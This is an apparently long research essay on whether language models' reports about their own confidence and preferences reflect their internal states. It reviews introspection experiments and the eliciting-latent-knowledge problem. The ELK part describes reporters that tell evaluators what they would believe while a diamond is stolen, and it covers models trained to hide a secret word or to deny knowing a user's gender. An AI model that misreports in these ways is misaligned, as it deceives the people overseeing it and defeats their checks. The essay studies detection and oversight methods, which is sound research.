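A model's report of its confidence is grounded only if the report would have been different had the confidence been different. A record of past reports can't establish this, even if they closely match the model's behaviour. Suppose a travel chatbot tends to recommend hotels near the city centre and, when asked what it looks for, says that a central location matters most. The report is accurate, but the chatbot learned from travel guides that favour central hotels, and the guides may have shaped its recommendations and its description of them separately. If a developer retrained it to recommend hotels in quiet suburbs, it might still give the same answer.

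A little algebra shows how convincing an ungrounded report can look. Let the state be $C=G+U$, where $G$ is the part that any well-read model would share and $U$ is peculiar to this one. Suppose that $G$ and $U$ are independent and vary equally from case to case, and that the report follows $G$ alone. Then

$$\text{corr}(C,G)=\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(G)\,[\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(U)]}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71$$

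A correlation of 0.71 would look like good self-knowledge, even though changing $U$ would change the state without changing the report. To rule this out, researchers can check whether an outsider who also knows $G$ predicts the state as well as the model does. They can also change the state and see whether the report changes with it, or look inside the model for a mechanism that produces both the behaviour and the report.

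### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the cross-prediction test to behaviour. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its response, such as the second character or whether it would pick the wealth-seeking option. Then they ran the prompt separately and compared the response with the prediction. They asked about a property because a model asked to predict the whole response could have just answered the prompt. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

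Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the first model's behaviour, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

| Target model | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
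|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The average advantage of self-prediction, calculated in the same way as $s$ but from accuracy, is (16.7 + 12.8)/2, or about 15 percentage points. In the tests on correctness, it was about 0.01 AUROC. The two measures have different scales, but 15 points is clearly a large advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not help the outside model much. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 points.

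Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own answers by simulating themselves. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. If so, the prediction comes from the same process that would have produced the answer. The researchers did not look inside the models to check, but their explanation fits what the models failed to predict, which included the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character and the length of a response. These depend on longer texts, and a long text will not fit into the computation behind a single token.

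Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon their own answers when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

A further experiment comes closer to testing for grounding by changing the behaviour the model had to describe. The researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about the model's own behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore tended to follow the change in behaviour, though nearly two-thirds of them did not match the new answers. The researchers call this evidence indirect. The extra training altered weights throughout the network,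 and it could have shifted the answers and the predictions in similar directions without either depending on the other.

These results are relevant to confidence in the sense of how often repeated attempts give the same answer. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". After self-prediction training, Llama's probabilities in a test of this kind were off by 8.7 points on average, down from 23.0. Training for cross-prediction reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so the model could not have learned these frequencies from them. A model that can estimate such frequencies might also be able to report how often it would answer "Idaho".

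Whether "Idaho" is right depends on facts outside the model, which is probably the main reason the advantage is large for letters and tiny for correctness.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Its answers about its own behaviour could therefore fit that behaviour best even if it had no access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to control for this by including near-twins, such as copies of the OLMo model that developers had trained from different random starting points. (Song also led the study that repeated the temperature test.)

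They chose a subject where the model's state is easy to measure. For a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, the model's own preference is

$$D=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and took the difference in log probability between the replies "1" and "2" as its reported preference, $M$. If model A has access to its own preferences, its reports $M_A$ should correlate more strongly with $D_A$ than with the $D_B$ of a very similar model.

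The 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, mostly picked the grammatical sentence by either method. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between a model's reports and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. A model's reports correlated no more strongly with its own preferences than with those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation was only about 0.03 higher than with those of unrelated models. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result for ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The paper concludes that models have no privileged access to what they know about language.

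The control for similarity is harder to pass than it looks. Suppose that a model's reports came entirely from its own preferences, plus some unrelated noise, and so had a correlation of $r$ with them. If the preferences of models A and B have a correlation of $\rho_{AB}$, then

$$\text{corr}(M_A,D_B)=r\,\rho_{AB}$$

This rises linearly with the similarity between the models, and the model's own case, where $\rho=1$, is the end of the line. A well-grounded report would therefore show no extra advantage for the model itself once similarity is accounted for. Song and colleagues required that extra advantage, but its absence does not rule out grounding.

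Other details do count against it. After the adjustment for similarity, the reports fitted unrelated models about 0.05 better than they should have, as expected if the reports drew on knowledge of English that all the models share ($G$ again). And with a correlation below 0.25, the reports give little information about the preferences, whatever the reports' source.

The probability a model gives to a string of words could also count as its confidence, so this result is fairly directly relevant to reports of confidence. But it concerns grammar and word choice, and the models had not been trained to report on themselves. The models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at predicting their own behavior before they were trained to do it.

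### Predicting the effect of a change

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) asked models about the causes of their own behavior. In one example, a script contains a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it. The researchers could then show a model its own transcript and ask whether renaming the parameters would change its answer.

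Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on 23,944 such claims about themselves and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the claims and only read the transcript, was about as accurate as the trained models or slightly better.

A tie like this could arise because the model's state lacks the information. The researchers also gave an outside predictor three tools for reading the target model's activations, and none improved its accuracy. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions explicitly named the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change Gemma's behaviour. A parameter's name may influence a model without the model representing that influence, and the model would then have no information about it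 to report.

Another team, led by Belinda Li, did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. The team planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and asked whether the answer would change without it. *Would this change your answer?* offers two explanations for the conflict. The advantage may be fragile, or a private signal may help only after a model has learned its target's general habits from the training data. Those habits are quick to learn when there is one kind of hint, but 24,000 examples may not be enough to learn them across thousands of different behaviours.

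These experiments give little reason to trust a model's explanation of why it is only 60% confident, though they don't test reports of confidence themselves.

Finding that an outside predictor is as accurate about a model as the model is about itself cannot show that the model's self-reports are ungrounded, because the outside predictor may have good evidence of its own. To find out whether a report depends on a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes.

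### Planting a concept

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Jack Lindsey. It begins by measuring what a concept such as bread does to a model's activations. The researcher records the activations for prompts about bread, $\mathbf{a}_{c}$, subtracts those for neutral prompts, $\mathbf{a}_{0}$, and adds the difference to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer while the model reads a question:

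$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,(\mathbf{a}_{c}-\mathbf{a}_{0})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The researcher tells the model that someone can inject "thoughts" into its network and does so on half of trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. The visible text is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

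Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither model claimed to detect one in the trials without an injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With so few trials, the actual false-alarm rates could still be several per cent, but that would be far below the detection rates.

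An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test for this, Lederman and Mahowald kept the injection but asked the model whether another model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it said "yes" as often to this question as to the one about itself. If a model gives the same answer regardless of which model the question is about, it is not reporting on its own state. Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this comparison differently in an earlier version of their paper, and they now describe that analysis as incomplete.

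At some layers, "yes" was much more common for the main question, which was about the model itself. Even at these layers, under one setting, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the main question's rate at that setting. The answers at these layers therefore seem to reflect real detection mixed with a good deal of suggestibility.

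The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of coherent replies at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The models' wrong guesses tended towards common, concrete, pleasant things whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partly detected the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

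Even the correct guesses may not be evidence of introspection. Pushing a model's activations towards the concept of bread makes it more likely to write "bread" in any context, including an answer about injected thoughts. When the injection stopped before the model began its reply, the model identified the concept correctly much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it was.

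If they are right, "yes" is grounded in the disturbance, and "bread" may only be a side effect. This matters for confidence because a grounded report of confidence has to reflect how confident the model is. A model that only noticed something odd would react the same way whether researchers had raised or lowered its confidence.

Pushing confidence directly raises the same difficulty as pushing a concept. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues made Gemma 3 27B abstain more often by pushing it towards low confidence. If the same push also lowered the percentages Gemma stated, those percentages might come from its lower confidence, or the push might simply have made low numbers and hesitant words more likely. To tell which, researchers could apply the push and ask Gemma how confident it is in its own answer and how confident some other model is in an answer given earlier. If both figures fell equally,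 the first would not be a report on Gemma's state.

A model can evidently register an injection in its middle layers, suppress the signal in its late layers and answer "no". Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials where the models said "no" despite an injection, and estimated from the middle layers how strongly the network favoured "yes" over "no". The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it dropped again in the late layers.

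### Neurofeedback

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from neuroscience in which a person lies in a scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen grow. A computer sets the circle's size from the person's brain activity, using a rule the person hasn't been told. People can gradually learn to produce the activity that makes the circle grow.

In the version for models, the researchers told a model to maximize a score while writing the same sentence on every turn. The score came from a probe on the model's activations that measured, for example, how positive the sentence's internal representation was. If the probe gave a probability $p$ of "positive", the score was $100p$, rounded down. In other sessions the researchers reversed the score or made it random.

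The sentence had to stay the same because an earlier study had let models write new ones. A model that sees high scores next to kind sentences can write another kind sentence, and its activations will change accordingly, but anyone reading the conversation could also write one. Aoki and colleagues therefore set two conditions for what they call strict privileged access to a quantity: an observer who sees only the model's input and output text must be unable to recover it reliably, and the model must be able to access it because its internal states encode it.

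These conditions are easier to apply than Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition of introspection because they specify what the observer may see. A researcher with a probe doesn't count as an observer, so a better probe could not end a model's privileged access. However, the second condition treats encoded information as accessible, and a model may not use everything its activations encode.

Four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each had 50 turns per sentence. The researchers compared normal with reversed scoring at the last turn on two measures, the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence. Across three data sets and five layers, this made 120 comparisons. Forty-five showed a significant difference in the right direction, but every effect was small. In the setting plotted in detail, the probe's output drifted upwards under all three kinds of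 scoring, including random scoring.

A model's failure to raise its score is weak evidence about whether it can report the state behind that score. People can often say that they are anxious without being able to stop, and a model might likewise be able to describe a state it can't control. The task was also hard, because the model had to use 50 scores to find one relevant direction among thousands in its activations. Aoki and colleagues say that failure does not rule out privileged access, though success would have been evidence for it.

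One of the three data sets contains true and false statements, and its probe measured how strongly the model's activations marked a statement as true. Only 8 of the 40 comparisons on this data set were significant, compared with 24 of 40 for positive and negative sentiment. This result doesn't support the idea that models can adjust at will how strongly their activations mark a statement as true.

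### Looking for a shared mechanism

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the travel chatbot's report could have independently. A report is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Under the paper's definition, only a report with both properties counts as introspection. The researchers wanted to know whether grounding leaves a physical trace inside the model that someone could find without understanding the report.

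They needed a model with preferences that it could not have picked up from ordinary text. So they invented 100 characters, each choosing within a single category of goods: Prometheus chooses hotels, and Gregor Samsa chooses washing machines. Each character has five random weights $p_i$ between −100 and 100, and values an option $x$ at

$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,\frac{x_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

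Suppose Prometheus gives guest ratings a weight of 100 and noise a weight of −50. One hotel is better rated than another by 0.5 of the possible range and noisier by 0.6 of the range, and they are otherwise alike. The first hotel scores 100 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.6 = 20 points higher, so Prometheus picks it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B only on such choices and never told it the weights. They then estimated its actual weights from new choices and, in a separate conversation, asked it to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The model could not see its earlier choices in that conversation, so it could not work out the weights by rereading them.

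| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At training step 1,000, the model chose well but described its choices badly. By step 3,000 it described them accurately, although nobody had trained it to do so. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to describe their choices.

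Before this training, all but the smallest Qwen model had described their choices more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense about hotels shaped both the choices and the reports. If so, this early accuracy is a case of the correlation through $G$. Common sense can't explain the later accuracy, because the weights were random.

To see what had changed between the two stages, the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer. Removals affected the faithful version's choices and reports five or six layers earlier than they affected the unfaithful version's. The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. It could not describe its preferences when they trained every layer, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They tentatively suggest that the model can put a preference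 into words only if the preference is stored early enough for the network's existing machinery for verbal reports to use it.

They then tried to tell faithful reporters from unfaithful ones without looking at the reports. They made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. In every pair, one model started from the unfaithful version at step 1,000 and the other from the faithful version at step 3,000. Training added a small set of weights to each. The researchers estimated how much every part of the added weights contributed to the choices, giving a list of numbers $\mathbf{a}$, and how much it contributed to the reports, giving a list $\mathbf{b}$. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

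$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the same parts of the model matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the patterns for the two tasks are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task they restored. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to restore the same amount.

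The two groups' scores overlap. If both followed bell curves with the reported standard deviations (0.26 and 0.10), a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method can separate the groups but can't classify an individual model.

All the faithful models started from the later version and all the unfaithful ones from the earlier version, so the difference in similarity may partly reflect some other effect of the extra training. A test within the earlier version alone avoids this problem. Across that version's 100 characters, attribution similarity correlated at only 0.20 with the accuracy of the reports (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38), which the researchers call a sign of life.

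A model that describes its preferences accurately but scores low on similarity might be a so-called "correct confabulator", meaning its report is true but comes from something other than those preferences. Checking only the report's accuracy would not reveal this.

In this experiment, the faithful model's report seems to come from the preferences that drive its choices, even though the model has no advantage over an outsider who sees those choices. The researchers recover each character's weights by fitting a simple statistical model to 16 choices, so the outsider needs no access to the network. Conversely, if a developer gives a model a private document that accurately describes its habits, the model can predict itself better than outsiders can, but its report comes from the document.

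An honest report of confidence has to come from the state it describes, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than an outsider's prediction. The search for a shared mechanism is therefore more relevant to honest reports of confidence than cross-prediction is, even though Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences, not confidence. Someone could adapt their method by comparing the parts of a network that determine whether it abstains with the parts that produce a stated percentage. The finding that Gemma 3 27B draws on an internal representation of confidence when asked for a rating is evidence of the same kind. It is the most direct evidence so far that a report of confidence can come from the state it describes, although it covers only one model.

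### A mixed record

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists privileged access among the field's hypotheses. It treats models that interpret themselves as one direction for research, and discusses concerns about them and ways to validate what they report. Atkinson and colleagues likewise present both positive and negative findings, and say that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate behaviour alone.

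Most of the positive findings come from narrow tasks. Models have predicted single letters of short answers, detected strong disturbances to their activations, and described preferences over five attributes. In two of these three cases, the models had also received extra training on the task or on closely related choices. When the state was just a preference between sentences, or the question was what caused a long response, self-prediction had no advantage or one too small to detect.

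Confidence in a one-word answer such as "Idaho" looks more like the first group. A model computes this confidence in a single step, the computed value can influence the next few words, and training can teach the model to state it. Confidence in the result of a long chain of reasoning looks more like the second group, and no experiment described here has shown that a model's report of it is grounded.

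## Does eliciting latent knowledge depend on access that only the model has?

A model can learn things that nobody questioning it can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train it to report them anyway. Their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with a story about a vault.

The vault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but the footage can look just as good for sequences that let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of the room in front of the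 camera.

In the bad cases, the predictor seems to have latent knowledge of the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the picture was up. People see only the footage. If they could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer that reflected the predictor's knowledge, they would reject the plan.

This question is about a diamond, and the predictor can contain the answer without having any beliefs about what it knows. Christiano and colleagues add that the people asking would not need to understand anything else about the system's mental state. So the problem doesn't require the model to have beliefs about its own mind, though it might still require access to the predictor's state that only the predictor has.

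### Two reporters with the same grades

To get answers in words, developers can attach a second output, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal computation. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will then answer the hard questions correctly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are on the pedestal. The human simulator uses the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

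People reach the right conclusion about every training scene, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. Training on their grades therefore doesn't favor the translator. If the graders ever make a mistake, the simulator gives the same wrong answer and gets the better grade.

The difference can be disastrous even if it rarely shows. Suppose that the system considers 10,000 plans.

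| What happens under the plan | Plans | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond goes, and the footage shows it | 9,800 | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The diamond stays | 50 | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| The diamond goes, but the footage looks normal | 150 | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The simulator's answers are correct for 98.5% of the plans. But the system carries out only plans that the reporter approves, and of the 200 that the simulator approves, 150 lose the diamond. If the system picks one of the 200 at random, the diamond has a 75% chance of disappearing.

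An outside predictor trained on graded answers has the same weakness as the human simulator. What it learns to estimate is

$$P(\text{the grader marks the answer right}\mid\text{question, answer})$$

Where people can tell what happened, the probability that they grade an answer as right equals the probability that it is right. The rodeo case is an example, because someone could always look up the hall of fame. Where people can't tell, they either leave the questions ungraded, so the outside predictor has no record to learn from, or grade them anyway, so it learns their opinion. More grades of the same kind only make it better at forecasting the grader.

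Better graders help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person plan the tampering and then label the footage, since she knows what she did. She might exploit one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, and a viewer who checked only three others would miss it. A reporter that simulated this viewer would lose marks, but one that simulated a viewer thorough enough to check all hundred flaws would not. AI assistants could teach the graders more, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed graders. That reporter would still give wrong answers once the system exploited an effect in the camera's transistors that even those graders didn't know about.

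An outside predictor could also use its own knowledge instead of grades, as Qwen did when it found the wrong date for America's entry into the war surprising. A second model that understood the vault might well know about the tampering, but people would then face the same problem of getting that knowledge out of it.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the argument mathematically. They represent the world as a diagram of variables joined by causal arrows and add nodes for the AI's decisions and reward. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it directly. But sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it.

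They define an honest answer as the AI's best guess. Let $o$ be what the AI observes and let $\Pr_A$ be the probabilities in its own model of the world. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if and only if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y$$

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, if the AI gives sunshine 40%, rain 35% and fog 25%, its honest answer is "The sun is shining", even though it thinks the sun probably isn't. They recognise that someone might instead be asking for the AI's confidence, and say the definition would then have to change. So their results do not directly cover reports such as "I am 60% sure". Like Evans and colleagues' definition, theirs requires an honest speaker to have beliefs about the weather, but not about its own beliefs.

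Their counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which outputs whatever the evaluator takes to be true. The evaluator may be a person or any other mechanism that grades the answers.

The first theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny. On a dry day when the other readings indicate fog, "sunny" gets the reward and "foggy" gets nothing. According to the theorem, if training includes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent (one that gets the highest possible expected reward in each training situation) is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, the truth is still the best guess about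 the verdict, so honest answers still get the highest expected reward.

In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a reward for saying what is true with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The same behaviour is best under both rewards during training, so training does not determine which one the agent will pursue in a situation where they favour different behaviour.

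Both theorems assume that the agent divides the world into the same variables as its developers do and is never wrong about what it observes. Assuming shared variables sets aside Christiano and colleagues' worry that a model might use concepts that people lack. This makes the developers' task easier, so it doesn't weaken a negative result. The first theorem also relies on earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that sufficiently capable agents must learn the causal structure of their environment. Their result requires that the agent's best choice depend on the state of the world and that its answers not influence anything else that affects its reward. A vault system that chose its plans according to the reporter's answers might break the second condition.

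The second theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training could produce either. If the strategy is indifferent and the evaluation simulator does perfectly in training, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others that score equally well, perhaps the simpler ones. But if the developers don't know whether honesty is the simpler solution, their strategy is still indifferent in this sense.

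The theorem is narrower than the paper's title implies. It shows that training cannot guarantee honesty if it depends only on feedback about the agent's behaviour, though an agent trained this way might still turn out honest. The theorem does not cover strategies that use the agent's internal workings to favour honest agents over simulators, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

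### Access that the reporter doesn't use

In the vault example, the human simulator has the same access to the predictor's state as the translator does, but it uses only the part of the predictor's computation that contains the predicted footage.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to penalize reporters for how they work inside, since grades alone can't distinguish the translator from the simulator. One idea is to penalize complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. However, if the predictor represents the world as atoms and the question is how many people are in the room, that mapping could be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

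Another idea is to penalize reporters that depend on what the predictor computes last. The predictor computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The translator can answer at that point, but the simulator has to wait, because the picture in front of the camera might tear later and reveal the theft. The penalty fails if a thief first takes control of the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he controls the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point is quicker than the translator, so the penalty favors it, even though it is wrong whenever he takes the diamond.

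The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe one family of proposals that used the information the simulator ignores. Two situations can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has it in the other. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, but the translator can give different answers. So developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

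The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices. The reporter works out how likely a person would consider each possibility, then uses the state to pick one with those probabilities. In the training scenes, people are certain about what happened, so the reporter always picks the right answer.

Suppose 100 equally likely internal states all go with the same normal-looking footage, and the diamond is gone in 10 of them. A person who saw the footage would put the chance of theft at 10%.

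| Reporter | States in which it says "Gone" | Thefts it reports | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator, giving the likelier answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Direct translator | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Random seed | 10 | 1 on average | 82 on average |

The last two reporters are equally sensitive to the state by any measure that counts only how much their answers vary. In both cases the answer carries the same amount of information about the state:

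$$-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.47\ \text{bits}$$

Yet the random-seed reporter misses nine thefts in ten, and is wrong more often than the simulator it was meant to improve on.

This reporter has access to the model's state, and the state causes the reporter's answers. But the answers are not grounded, because they do not vary with the right feature of the state, and people learn nothing useful about the diamond from them.

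### Probes that disagree with the model

If the task is to read the right feature, a researcher with a probe might do it as well as the model could. Early work seemed to show this. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) showed that researchers could find probes without labelled answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) report that such probes were slightly more accurate about facts than the models' own answers.

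A probe trained without labels isn't fitted to graders' opinions, but someone still has to decide what the division it finds among the activations means. "True" and "what people would call true" divide easy sentences the same way, so success on those sentences can't show which of the two the probe has found.

Some researchers took the disagreement between probes and outputs as a sign that models "lie". Liu and colleagues studied this disagreement in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using probes trained on labelled data. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). Sting was the singer of a band called The Police, and in their opening example, a model asked whether he is a police officer favours "yes", while the probe favours "no". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

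| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, asked directly | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, asked directly | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues then measured how often the probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, as one would expect if a model knew the truth and said something else. This was rare except on CREAK, where the models' own answers were barely better than guessing. They think a better prompt might have changed that result. Most disagreements arose because the probe or the model was unsure, and the probes did better largely because their probabilities were better calibrated. On some questions, the model was confidently right and the probe was unsure. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the six cases.

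The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had trained on labelled examples and the models had not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but did 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. So the early results are weak evidence that a probe can recover knowledge missing from a model's answers. They also concern questions that people can grade.

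Some such probes also fail on new kinds of sentence, as Levinstein and Herrmann objected. This is a nuisance for a user who can check the answers, but it is nearly fatal for eliciting latent knowledge, because the method is needed on questions that differ from the training questions, where nobody would notice the failure.

The vault example does better on their other test, under which information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, because the predictor uses the fact of the tampering to work out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues think the clearest sign that a model knows its answer is false is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. By contrast, a chatbot's activations might differ between true and false sentences without that difference affecting anything the chatbot does, and then it would be doubtful whether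 the chatbot had any knowledge to elicit.

### Models that read activations

A probe answers one question. Newer methods train a second language model to read activations and describe them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and put placeholder tokens into its prompt. At each placeholder, they add a vector $\mathbf v$ from the target's activations to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf h$, scaled to the same length:

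$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\lVert\mathbf h\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}$$

They then ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text is positive. The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and guesses at neighbouring words.

Researchers tested oracles, which read a model's activations, on models that others had trained to withhold information. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. Other versions had been trained to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle outperformed the earlier methods on this task too. A third party can therefore sometimes recover information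 that a model uses but does not disclose, without relying on the model's own testimony.

Asking a model sometimes works better than reading its activations, and can work much better when the model is willing to talk. On one of the three kinds of secret, the best method without access to activations did better than the oracle. It had the model complete a user's message that began "The secret is". In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered facts such as a favourite food about 14% of the time. The models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions correctly.

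Activation oracles also often guess when they are unsure. Further training can make them worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on the activations of secret-keeping models became unable to read particular concepts.

A more basic worry is that the reader may report its own knowledge instead of the target's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained to interpret Llama's activations averaged 64% correct, and so did Llama without this training when it saw only the text. For Mistral's Ministral, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. Activations retain enough of the input for another model to reconstruct it, so a reader can recover the text and answer from its own knowledge. When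 the researchers gave the reader knowledge that the target lacked, the reader often presented it as the target's.

Such a reader is another form of human simulator. It recovers the input from the target's activations and reports what it would itself conclude from it. The secret-word test is a good safeguard against this, because the oracle is a copy of the original model and never learned the secret. But the test works only because researchers planted the word and know the answer.

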